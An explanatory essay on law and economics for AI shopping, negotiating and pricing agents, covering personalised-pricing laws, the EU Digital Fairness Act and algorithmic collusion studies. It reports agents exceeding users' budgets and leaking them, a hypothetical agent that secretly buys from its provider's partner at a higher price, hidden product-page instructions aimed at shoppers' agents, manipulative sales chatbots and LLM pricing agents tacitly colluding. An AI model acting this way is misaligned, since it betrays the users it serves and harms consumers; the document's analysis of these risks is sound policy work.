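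US courts treat insider trading as a form of fraud under Rule 10b-5, and they do not punish a trader merely for knowing more than the other side. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), an employee of a financial printer worked out the names of takeover targets from documents that left them blank, and bought the targets' shares. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because he owed no duty to the shareholders who sold to him. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Court held that a trader can also be liable for using confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. The printer's employee would probably lose under that rule today, because he misused information that clients had entrusted to his employer.

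An agent that draws its conclusions from lawful data has usually deceived nobody and betrayed no confidence. For example, a fund's agent might count the cars in satellite photographs of a retailer's car parks and predict poor sales before the company announces them. That prediction could be worth as much to the fund as a stolen memo. The legal position may differ if the data came with a promise about its use, for example if an app had told users it would keep their location records private.

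The same reasoning mostly protects the headphone shop, which makes no false statement when it charges Ruth $85. An unfairness case against the shop would be at least as strong as the one against the supermarket, but it is untested enough that several states have written specific rules.

### State laws on personalised prices

New York began by requiring disclosure. Under its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025, businesses that advertise or display a price set by an algorithm with the customer's personal data must display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" (Volokh, 2025, *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"*). The exemptions include insurance, some other financial products and some goods sold by subscription, according to the law firm Benesch.

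The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued on free-speech grounds, and a federal court dismissed the case in October 2025. The federation appealed before the end of the year and filed its *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026) in January. According to MLex's *National Retail Federation may appeal New York algorithmic pricing law ruling* (2025), the retailers' main complaint is that the notice makes them look nefarious when they are only rewarding loyal customers.

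The notice gives shoppers too little information. Ruth, paying $85, and Dan, paying $55, would read the same sentence, and neither could tell from it who was paying more. The notice might still prompt Ruth to check another shop, which is the best protection she has.

In 2026 states began to ban the practice. Maryland's law, in force since 1 October, forbids food retailers and delivery services to use personal data to set higher prices. Consumer Reports criticises the law for not defining the standard price that a higher price is measured against. If the law covered headphones, the shop could post a price of $90 and call Ruth's $85 and Dan's $55 discounts. The law also exempts loyalty programmes and lets companies set prices for narrow groups of customers. Only the state's attorney general can sue, after giving the company 45 days to fix the violation.

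New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act is stricter than Maryland's law. It covers groceries and many household goods, forbids any pricing strategy that varies prices for individuals or groups according to personal data, and lets consumers sue, including in class actions, as Mondaq's *New Jersey Enacts First-In-The-Nation Private Right Of Action For Surveillance Pricing* (2026) explains. The supermarket that times each customer's coffee discount by loyalty-card records was a plausible example of a gap in the law, but on that description the Act will probably prohibit the scheme from 1 August 2027. Maryland's exemption for loyalty programmes would probably protect it.

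Connecticut has also banned surveillance pricing by retailers and delivery services. New York's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act in June 2026, which would be the first economy-wide ban if the governor signs it, according to *How State Actions Are Reshaping Surveillance Pricing Risk* (Kallen, Auty and Sebastian, 2026). California's legislature sent its governor a ban for retailers at the end of August. The state's Chamber of Commerce objected that the ban would restrict personalised discounts, but supporters replied that shops could still offer discounts if they explained who qualifies (KALW, *California lawmakers have passed a bill to ban surveillance pricing*, 2026).

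The Chamber has a point, since a ban that restores the single price helps Ruth if that price is $60 but keeps Dan from buying if it is $90. Published discounts are a reasonable compromise. A student discount might let Dan buy, and Ruth could see that it exists.

### When both sides send an agent

Shoppers could use their own agent to bargain with a seller's agent, but it would have to be about as good as the seller's. They can hardly judge whether it is, because they see the price it obtained but not the price a better agent would have obtained.

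In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a weaker agent costs its user. They had AI models bargain over 50 products chosen at random from a set of 100 real ones, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its user's budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. Nine models played both roles against each other and themselves, with five different budgets and at most 30 rounds of negotiation.

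To measure the financial effect of unequal strength between agents, Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and three other models as weak ones. They compared the pairings on the 39 negotiations that all of them had completed.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | Baseline |
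| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

Buyers with weak agents lost surprisingly little, and sellers with weak agents lost several times as much. The table shows sellers' losses in revenue, so their profits after the wholesale cost must have fallen by a larger percentage. This is mildly reassuring for people who shop with a weak agent, but less so for a family that uses one to sell its car or house to a company with a better agent. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the most expensive items dominate the last column, and the percentages may not hold for inexpensive items.

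Weak agents also revealed their users' budgets. Buyers' agents were instructed not to do this unless necessary, but many did as soon as the seller's agent asked. Some sellers' agents then aimed for the disclosed figure even when it was above the retail price, and the buyers' agents accepted. A seller can therefore learn a customer's limit this way without surveillance data. Qwen2.5-7B also agreed to spend more than its user's budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1.

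These models are now old, and newer ones do not always exploit an informational advantage. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports experiments in which five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargained over cheap everyday goods. When only the seller's agent was fully informed, the buyer's agent took well over half of the surplus, the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. Game theory predicts the opposite. The informed agents may have been too candid or too generous to use what they knew. A seller who noticed would have good reason to look for a tougher agent, so the result is weak evidence of which agents sellers will eventually use.

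All of these are simulations in which no person stood to lose money. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three with help from an AI model. The groups increased their joint gains significantly only when the AI acted for them as a delegate, yet 44% of participants preferred an AI that only gave advice and 19% preferred the delegate. People who received advice often changed or ignored it. Delegating to an AI can therefore increase joint gains, at least when everyone has access to the same capable model.

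The outcome may depend on the user as well as the model. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Imas and colleagues found in 2025 that results still varied substantially between the people who had delegated their bargaining. Good instructions might make up for part of a weaker model's disadvantage, although neither experiment with people, as described, isolates the effect of one side having a weaker agent.

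No general rule requires a seller to tell buyers that its agent is better than theirs, just as a landlord need not tell a tenant that he has the better lawyer. Such a rule would be hard to write because an agent's ability varies with the task and changes with every new model. Independent tests of shopping agents, published like crash-test ratings, would probably help buyers more than a disclosure rule.

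### The loyalty problem

A capable agent may still work against its user if its provider earns money from sellers. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) calls this the agentic loyalty problem. In the paper's example, a user asks for an item at less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys at $450 because its provider has a deal with that seller. The user has no reason to complain, because the price is within budget and the agent never discloses the lower offer.

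A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Under agency law, everything an agent does within the relationship must benefit the principal, the person the agent represents. If you send someone to buy widgets for $10,000 and he finds them for $9,000, he cannot bill you $10,000 and keep the difference.

That duty does not carry over neatly to software because the agency relationship that triggers it is missing. Such a relationship arises when one person agrees to act for another and under the other's control. An AI system cannot agree to anything or pay damages, and its provider may never have agreed to act as the user's agent.

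The provider can also easily favour itself by putting instructions in the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's request and the user normally does not see. Riedl and Desai point out that the specification OpenAI published in February 2025 required models to obey the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's.

Consumer law covers part of this problem. A provider that takes secret payments from sellers while presenting its agent as the shopper's own is probably deceiving the shopper, for the same reason as a provider that hides its chatbot's sponsors. This would be hard to prove, because someone would have to reconstruct the offers the agent passed over. If the provider discloses on page 12 of its terms that it "may receive commissions", the deception case is weaker, even though the shopper still pays $25 too much.

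Agency law could be extended to cover the rest. Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to be loyal to their users, and they expect courts may look to agency law when deciding who is liable. They argue that firms that adopt good practices early tend to do better in court. For example, eBay spent almost $20 million a year policing counterfeits and other fraud, which helped it win a lawsuit brought by the jeweller Tiffany.

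Voluntary loyalty is a weak remedy when disloyalty is profitable and hard to detect. A legislature could instead make the provider a fiduciary, legally required to put the user's interests first, whenever its agent spends the user's money. The provider could then be liable for the $25 even if it had buried a disclosure in its terms. The duty seems fair for an agent that people trust with their bank cards, though it might also end agents that are free to use and funded by commissions.

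Riedl and Desai add a disclosure problem for the other side of the deal. A seller needs to know whom an agent represents to judge whether that person can pay. Online payment systems already check this in most purchases, but the problem remains when an agent makes promises before any payment. For example, bots book restaurant tables for resale and leave the restaurant with empty seats if nobody buys the reservations.

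Users may earn less when their agents disclose that they are AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) estimates that, in a group-bargaining experiment, players labelled as human earned about £0.07 more from two-player agreements than players labelled as AI. The difference is small, but it gives users a reason to prefer agents that conceal that they are AI.

Loyalty to the user also conflicts with avoiding harm to others. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that buys a record player from the more expensive of two sellers because that seller is committed to ending animal cruelty, a value the agent learned in training. They consider this disloyal because the user pays more because of the agent's values, and they think agents should serve their users in everything except breaking the law. Such an agent would protect its user from hidden commissions. But if its user were the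 headphone shop, it would also charge Ruth $85 wherever the law allowed, and if it met a weaker agent that revealed its own user's budget, it would have every reason to exploit that.

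## The UK's guidance and the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took the view that existing consumer law applies to selling through AI agents, and published guidance on how to follow it. In November the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that includes an article on agents that buy things for consumers.

### The British guidance

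Under the CMA's guidance, a firm must treat customers fairly whether they deal with a person or an AI agent. The firm should tell customers they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. Before using an agent, it should make sure the agent will respect refund and cancellation rights and will not mislead people by what it says or leaves out. Afterwards, someone with suitable experience should regularly review what the agent does. The firm should correct problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable ones. A firm that buys its agent from another company still has to check that the supplier took the right steps.

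The guidance includes worked examples. If a refund agent keeps overlooking a shop's extended returns policy, the shop should refine the agent's prompts. A service whose agent looks for the cheapest deals should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links it has with suppliers. So a British provider whose agent passed over a $425 offer to buy from a business partner at $450 would at least have to disclose the partnership.

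The UK's guidance is based on existing law. Many of the duties come from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on unfair practices have applied since April 2025, according to *The Digital Fairness Act*, a briefing by the trade association techUK. The CMA can fine firms itself, and the maximum fine is at least £300,000, however small the firm's turnover.

A great advantage of existing law is that it applies to a new kind of agent as soon as a firm launches it. But a careless employee could also commit every failure in the CMA's examples, such as giving customers wrong information about a product. A supermarket that wanted to know whether its agent is allowed to time discounts to miss each customer's usual shopping day would learn little from the guidance. It would have to interpret the 2024 Act itself, or wait for the CMA or a court to do so.

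The advice on testing has a similar limit. The CMA suggests A/B tests, in which a firm tries two versions of something on different customers and compares the results. A shop that chooses between two sales scripts by revenue will keep the one that steers customers if it sells more. If the shop also checked for legal compliance, as the CMA advises, it would remove any false claims but have no reason to remove lawful pressure.

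### What the EU would keep

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), COM(2026) 1100, would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 but carry over its substance, including the general test of unfairness, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and the blacklist. The new blacklist would contain 52 practices, according to the law firm Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). The act would be a regulation, which applies directly everywhere in the EU, so one text would replace the 27 national versions of the directive.

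The Commission based the proposal on its Fitness Check of October 2024, a review of how three consumer directives worked between 2017 and 2023. The review concluded that the directives' broad principles were still sound but found gaps and legal uncertainties. The Commission now describes the 2005 directive as a general safety net that predates influencer marketing, personalisation and in-app purchases.

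The directive gives special protection to groups who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new text refers to disability instead of infirmity and adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". This addition is relevant to the fear that firms will learn when a particular person is tired, lonely or short of money. A court could well apply it to a man whose wife died last week, but probably not to someone who is merely tired after work, because tiredness is rarely grave enough.

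### New rules on interfaces and personal data

The proposal adds a chapter on digital fairness, and any breach of it would automatically be an unfair practice. An authority would have to prove the breach, but not that the trader had also fallen short of professional diligence, the care and honesty that the general test requires.

Article 10 concerns dark patterns, or manipulative interface designs. It would forbid traders to set up or run a website or app that will probably "deceive or manipulate" the people who use it, or that significantly distorts their buying decisions in some other way. The EU's Digital Services Act contains similar wording but applies it only to online platforms, whereas Article 10 would cover every trader with an online interface. The blacklist would also name particular dark patterns, such as pre-ticked boxes for extra products and false claims that an item has almost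 sold out. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026) adds "confirm shaming", in which a website tries to make people feel guilty about leaving.

Under Article 17, traders would have to let adults switch off four kinds of feature that encourage compulsive use. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) lists them:

- automatic or uninterrupted play;
- notifications unconnected to the user's own activity;
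- rewards for engaging at set times or more often;
- features that simulate a personal relationship.

The relationship features include persistent prompts to keep talking to a chatbot, so the rule would apply to AI companions. The rule seems to allow these features to stay on until the user finds the setting to turn them off.

Article 12 would forbid advertising based on profiling, the automated analysis of someone's personal data, only when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or when the profiling uses special categories of data, such as data about health or religion. According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, count product rankings and recommendations as advertising for this purpose.

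Article 13 would forbid a trader to use profiling to set a personalised price that is likely to harm the customer, but only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is under 18 or vulnerable. The rule would not help Ruth, who pays $85 for headphones that Dan gets for $55, if she was just an adult in a hurry. New Jersey's law on groceries and household goods is stricter because it protects every customer.

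The knowledge requirement could easily go unmet. Suppose a pricing agent learns that people who recently ordered funeral flowers accept higher prices. It raises their prices without labelling anyone as bereaved, and nobody at the shop looks into the reason. The shop has taken advantage of vulnerable customers, but it may not "know" that they are vulnerable. Traders would have no duty to process extra data to find out, which gives the shop an incentive not to look.

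### Agents that buy for consumers

The 2005 directive does not mention software that makes contracts for people, but Article 26 of the proposal would regulate it. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the article covers any "automated system" that can take actions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. It would apply to traders who make such systems available to consumers, including retailers with their own shopping assistants and companies whose agents buy from many shops. It would not apply to financial services.

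When someone first used an agent, the provider would have to ask how much freedom the agent should have. The user could choose to confirm every contract, only certain contracts (for example, those above a maximum price) or none, and could change that choice at any time. Before the user confirmed a contract, the agent would have to present the key information about it. Users would keep their consumer rights even if they let the agent buy on its own.

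A stricter rule would apply if the provider received any payment for proposing a contract or had another conflict of interest involving the seller. The agent would have to disclose the conflict and ask the user to confirm the purchase, even if the user had told it never to ask.

This rule addresses much of the agentic loyalty problem. The agent with a $425 offer and a $450 offer could no longer buy from its provider's business partner without telling the user. William Fry calls the rule a duty of loyalty written as a product specification, but that seems generous, because a loyal agent would buy at $425. As the firm describes it, the rule requires the agent to disclose the conflict and obtain consent, but the firm doesn't mention any requirement to show the user the $425 offer. If nearly every purchase involves a commission, users may also start clicking "confirm" out of habit.

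The rule could still change how companies earn money from agents. An agent funded by subscriptions could buy on its own within limits set by its user, while one funded by commissions would have to ask before each purchase. That would make the commission-funded agent less convenient, which would probably deter conflicts of interest better than a notice in the agent's terms. William Fry points out that a retailer's assistant might never be able to buy from the retailer's own catalogue without asking, because the retailer has an interest in selling its products.

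Article 26 protects the person who uses the agent and binds the company that provides it, so it binds a seller only if the seller also provides the agent. A seller could try to mislead a shopper's agent, for example by hiding instructions to it on a product page. Article 10 forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers, but William Fry finds nothing in it about manipulating their agents. The general rules on unfair practices may help, depending on whether a court treats the agent's decision as the consumer's own. The same uncertainty would arise if a seller's agent asked a buyer's less capable agent for the buyer's budget and then raised the price to match.

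The EU proposal would also leave the validity of contracts to national law, so 27 legal systems would determine who bears the loss when an agent misreads an instruction. Shops would remain free to turn agents away, and the proposal would not settle disputes like the one in the United States between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Amazon won a preliminary injunction over Perplexity's shopping agent, but an appeals court vacated the injunction in August 2026.

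### Fines and evidence

A companion proposal would revise the Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation, which governs how national authorities work together. For the first time, the Commission could investigate breaches of consumer law and impose fines, up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. It could do so only for infringements that, according to Jones Day, harm consumers in at least two-thirds of the member states, together holding at least two-thirds of the EU's population. Smaller cases would stay with national authorities, whose maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

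The two ceilings can differ greatly. For example, a company might have a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, of which €500 million comes from the three countries where its agent broke the law. National authorities might be limited to fining it €20 million. If the company had done the same thing throughout the EU, the Commission could fine it up to €600 million.

This threshold suits diffuse harm quite well, because it depends on how many countries a practice reaches rather than how much each person loses. However, techUK reports that the Commission's powers would not cover firms with fewer than 250 employees and a turnover below €50 million. That exemption is sensible for ordinary small businesses, but an AI agent may let a small firm deal with customers in all 27 EU countries.

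Courts and authorities could also order a company to disclose evidence of how an online practice is designed and how it works, subject to protection for trade secrets. Such an order could supply missing proof by revealing a written instruction to hide persuasion, like the one in the bookshop experiment, or at least the sales tests that led the company to adopt a particular script.

### True, labelled and tailored persuasion

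Suppose a shop's chatbot recommends a sponsored mattress for €1,100 to a customer who would have been just as happy with one for €800. The chatbot labels the recommendation as sponsored and makes only true statements, but it emphasises the points most likely to persuade this customer and describes the cheaper mattress without enthusiasm.

The CMA's guidance contains nothing against this. But the UK's 2024 Act, like EU law, prohibits practices that breach professional diligence and are likely to change the average consumer's decision, so a claimant could argue that this is such a practice. The guidance does not indicate how the CMA would respond to that argument.

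In the EU, the general test already covers part of the practice. As with the bookshop's labelled persuasion, the main obstacle is the test's requirement of professional diligence, which courts measure against honest market practice or good faith. Honest mattress sellers have always adapted their pitch to the customer. The rule on misleading actions may be more useful, because a seller can break it even with accurate information if the overall presentation is likely to deceive. A chatbot's pitch could therefore be unlawful today if it left the customer believing that the cheaper mattress was unsuitable, even if each sentence was true.

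What the new articles would add depends largely on where the chatbot gets its material. The table gives the likely results.

| What the pitch draws on | General rules, already in force | What the new articles would add |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes the customer typed into the chat | Weak case | Arguable breach of Article 10 |
| A profile that includes her treatment for insomnia | Arguable | Breach of Article 12 |
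| A profile showing that her husband has just died | Stronger case, as an aggressive practice | Arguable breach of Article 10 |
| A profile of a customer the shop knows to be 16 | Arguable | Breach of Article 12 |

An ordinary adult's protection depends almost entirely on how a court reads the word "manipulate" in Article 10. The court would first have to accept that a chatbot's choice of words is part of how the shop operates its interface, which seems likely. It would then have to distinguish manipulation from good salesmanship. techUK calls the definition of dark patterns "somewhat vague", and no practice on the blacklist, as reported, resembles describing a rival product truthfully but unenthusiastically.

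Article 12 is much clearer, but under it, whether a practice is lawful depends on the type of data used. Using a health record to sell a mattress would be unlawful, while using a bereavement might not be, although a bereaved customer is probably easier to pressure. An agent built only to follow the law could stop using the health record and look for substitutes, such as purchases of blackout curtains and herbal tea. A regulator might argue that these purchases also reveal something about the customer's health, but the shop would have grounds to dispute that.

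According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. Article 12 does not contain that ban. The ban would have given the widow a better claim than she has under the proposal.

### Whether Europe needs the new law

Industry groups argued against new legislation before the Commission published its text. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association, said a new act would only duplicate existing rules, since EU consumer law rests on principles that can adapt to new practices. Bitkom (2025), its German counterpart, objected that the term "dark patterns" had no clear definition, which made it hard to judge whether they needed more regulation.

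Critics can fairly say that some parts of the proposal duplicate existing law. A fake claim that only two seats remain, for example, is already misleading under the 2005 directive. Yet the Commission estimates that more than 80% of popular shopping websites and apps contain manipulative tactics, which cost consumers €10.3 billion a year, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*. That is a diffuse harm of about €23 for each person in the EU. If many of these tactics are already unlawful, the estimate supports stronger enforcement more than it supports new prohibitions. But a specific ban makes enforcement easier. If pre-ticked boxes are banned, for example, an authority only has to show that the box was pre-ticked.

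The duplication argument is much weaker for agents that buy for consumers. The general rules do not require a provider to ask how much freedom its agent should have, or to get the user's consent to each purchase that earns the provider a commission.

*Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, a February 2026 report from the think tank CERRE, took a middle position. It warned that the act would overlap with sector-specific rules, but it also recommended banning advertising based on profiling minors where traders are reasonably certain of the minors' age. Article 12 follows that recommendation closely.

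Other critics find the proposal too timid. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) quotes one accusation that the Commission "chose to bow to the tech bros". In a May policy brief, DSA Observatory (2026) made a more precise suggestion, that the law should expressly treat the exploitation of digital asymmetry or vulnerability as a breach of professional diligence. Digital asymmetry is the advantage a trader gains by knowing more than the customer and controlling the setting in which the customer chooses. The definition of professional diligence, as Legal 500 reports it, still refers only to skill, care, honest market practice and good faith. DSA Observatory's wording would have helped the mattress buyer far more than a longer blacklist would.

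Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome much of the proposal, including the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. But they question its scope and coherence. They call the act's title a misnomer because the act would govern unfair practices in physical shops as well as online. They also leave open whether it would protect consumers well enough when AI agents or personalised prices are involved.

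### How long the correction takes

The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal, and any of its articles may change. In early December 2026, techUK reported that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had not yet developed their positions. Once they have, the two must negotiate a common text with the Commission's help.

The Commission first raised the possibility of new legislation in 2020 and held a public consultation in 2022, according to Legal 500's *Inside The EU's Planned Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Fitness Check followed in October 2024 and the proposal 25 months later. According to the same article, which was written before the proposal appeared, the act is unlikely to be in force before the end of 2028. The proposal allows traders another 12 months after that, so the new duties might first apply at the end of 2029, about seven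 years after the consultation.

The EU takes about seven years to overhaul a whole field of consumer law, but consumers have some protection in the meantime because the general test of unfairness still applies. Narrower laws can also take effect sooner. Maryland's ban on using personal data to raise grocery prices took effect a little over two years after the Federal Trade Commission began asking companies about tools that could do this.

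Rules on agents are a partial exception to the pattern of law following harm. *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act Part 6*, an article by the law firm Freshfields, lists automated contracting among the key issues in the Fitness Check. The review period for that check ended in 2023, when few consumers had an agent that could buy anything. The Commission anticipated that people would delegate their shopping, and Article 26 could apply before most of them do. Foreseeing that agents would make contracts was easier than foreseeing which selling methods they would discover.

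The proposal would also speed up some later corrections. At present only the legislature can change the blacklist. Under the proposal, the Commission could add dark patterns by delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the legislature has given it, without proposing a new law each time. Sibony and colleagues want this power to cover the entire blacklist, because new unfair practices also arise offline. But the power could face a constitutional objection, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law to the legislature, and an outright ban might count as essential. If the EU's courts agreed, Parliament and the Council would have to legislate before a dark pattern that an agent invented in 2030 could be added to the list.

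## Pricing agents that keep prices high without an agreement

The European proposal mostly regulates what a trader may do to its own customers. Customers can also lose money because of how several traders' agents respond to one another, even if every agent shows everyone the same price and hides nothing.

Suppose two petrol stations face each other on a country road, and each has a pricing agent that can read the other's sign. If one agent cuts its price by two cents, it wins customers for a few minutes. Then the other agent matches the cut, and both stations sell about as much fuel as before for less money. After enough of these rounds, an agent stops cutting. If it tries a slightly higher price and the other follows, both earn more, so they stay there. Prices can end up well above the competitive level without the stations communicating, which economists call tacit collusion.

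### The standard simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set out the simulated market that many later researchers have used. Two firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same moment, round after round. Each product has a quality of 2 and costs 1 to make. Customers can also buy nothing, which is worth 0 to them. The last number, 0.25, measures differentiation, or how different the products seem to customers. If it were close to 0, nearly everyone would buy the cheaper product. The share of customers who buy from firm 1 follows a formula called logit demand, in which p₁ and p₂ are the two prices:

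q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The competitive price is the one at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. When both firms have the same share q, this price is p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − q), which works out at 1.47. A single owner of both firms would instead choose p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2q), or 1.92. The owner charges more because it loses nothing when a customer switches from one of its products to the other. With 100 customers, each round looks like this:

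| Prices | Sales per firm | Customers who buy nothing | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive: both 1.47 | 47 | 6 | 22.3 |
| Joint monopoly: both 1.92 | 36 | 27 | 33.7 |
| One firm undercuts: 1.66 against 1.92 | 62 and 22 | 16 | 41.2 and 20.0 |

A firm that cuts its price below the joint-monopoly level earns about 7 more for one round. If its rival responds with the competitive price, both firms earn about 11 less than before the cut in every round of the price war. The cut is not worth making even if the war lasts only one round, provided that the firm values profit in the next round nearly as much as profit in the current one.

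Researchers summarise the outcome with the collusion index, in which π is the firms' average profit, πᴺ the competitive profit and πᴹ the joint-monopoly profit:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

For example, an average profit of 28 gives an index of (28 − 22.3)/(33.7 − 22.3), or 0.5.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning programs, which use a simple kind of reinforcement learning, set the prices in this market. Each program keeps a table of estimated long-run profits, with one entry for each price it could charge after each pair of prices in the previous round. After each round, it updates the entry for the price it just charged, using the profit it earned and the best profit it expects to follow. It picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate.

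The programs had no information about the market and could not communicate, yet the collusion index ended between 0.7 and 0.9 across the learning settings tested. It was lower with three or four firms, but still substantial.

High prices alone do not establish collusion, because a program may simply not have learned that a lower price would be more profitable. Calvano and colleagues found better evidence. When one program cut its price, its rival did too, and both then gradually returned to the earlier level. Prices were close to the competitive level when programs had no record of the previous round, and so could not respond to a rival's cut, or when they gave little weight to future profit.

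Critics object that this learning is far too slow to matter. At a typical setting, the programs needed 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take 97 years in a shop that changed its prices every hour. However, the programs began to raise prices well before they settled.

Another objection is that the collusion is an artefact of poor learning. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, recounts findings that similar prices can arise because programs stop experimenting too early. If so, a better program would undercut them and prices would fall. Calvano and colleagues partly answer this objection. In the setting they examined most closely, each program ended up making the best possible response to the other in about half of the sessions, and the programs usually came close in the rest.

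Whether pricing programs keep prices high without an agreement depends on the program and the market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) paired seven standard learning programs in a market with identical products, where the cheaper seller wins every customer. After ten million rounds, prices in 25 of the 28 pairings were close to the competitive level. Critics are therefore right that trial-and-error learning does not reliably produce collusion.

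### German petrol stations

Evidence from a real market suggests that slow learning by pricing agents offers little protection against high prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations across Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations did not announce that they had bought the software, so the economists inferred that a station had done so if at least two of three things changed abruptly within four weeks: how often it changed its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to rivals. About 30% of stations met this test.

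The software made no significant difference to a station's margin if it was the only station in its postcode. In postcodes with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but the average margin rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or roughly 38%, if both did. In the published version, Assad and colleagues (2024) also report that margins in areas with three stations rose only if all three adopted the software.

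Better demand forecasts are unlikely to explain this, because a station with no competitor would benefit from them too. The timing also fits collusion. Margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted the software, and stations became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut.

The main weakness is that Assad and colleagues did not observe the software itself and had to infer which stations used it. Their results therefore cannot establish whether neighbouring stations had bought from the same supplier, which would matter in court.

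Since 2013, German fuel stations have had to report every price change to a public database in real time. The government introduced this rule partly because it was worried about tacit collusion and wanted drivers to find cheap fuel. But pricing software that tracks rivals can presumably use the same information.

### Language models and the wording of instructions

Language models do not need long training in a particular market, so the objection about speed does not apply to them. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the standard market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the prices from the last 100 rounds and its own sales and profits, and could leave written plans for its next turn. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention price wars, retaliation or that its rival was also a program.

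The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other reminded it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both produced prices above the competitive level, but the first produced much higher ones, with profits close to the joint-monopoly level. The second produced an average price of 1.69 and a collusion index of about 0.55. The reminder gave the agents no new information, because agents with the first instructions also answered, when asked, that lower prices sell more.

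The agents' plans to avoid price wars explain part of the result. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, its next price was 0.04 higher on average. The effect is small, but it is evidence that the plans influence prices. In another test, they told agents that profit now is better than profit later, which should make future retaliation less of a deterrent. Prices hardly changed, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

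In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions. The average price was 1.79 and the collusion index was about 0.43. GPT-5.2 colluded less profitably than GPT-4 had, but customers still paid well above the competitive price.

### Other models, more firms and orders not to collude

Real competitors rarely use identical agents, and differences between agents might break up tacit collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the standard market, mainly with a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1, and repeated some tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The table shows average prices relative to the competitive price. The joint-monopoly price would be 31% above the competitive price.

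| Agents | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both value future profit | +22% | +57% |
| Only one values future profit | +10% | +36% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| Both value future profit, but with orders not to collude | Not tested | −29% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile. This fits the DeepSeek results fairly well but the GPT-5-mini results much less well, because there the differences between agents lowered prices but still left them above the joint-monopoly level.

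The collusion index can understate the harm to customers when prices are very high. If both firms charge 57% above the competitive price, the demand formula implies that nearly two-thirds of customers buy nothing and the index is only about 0.14. Customers are then worse off than under a cartel that maximizes its profits, even though the firms gain little.

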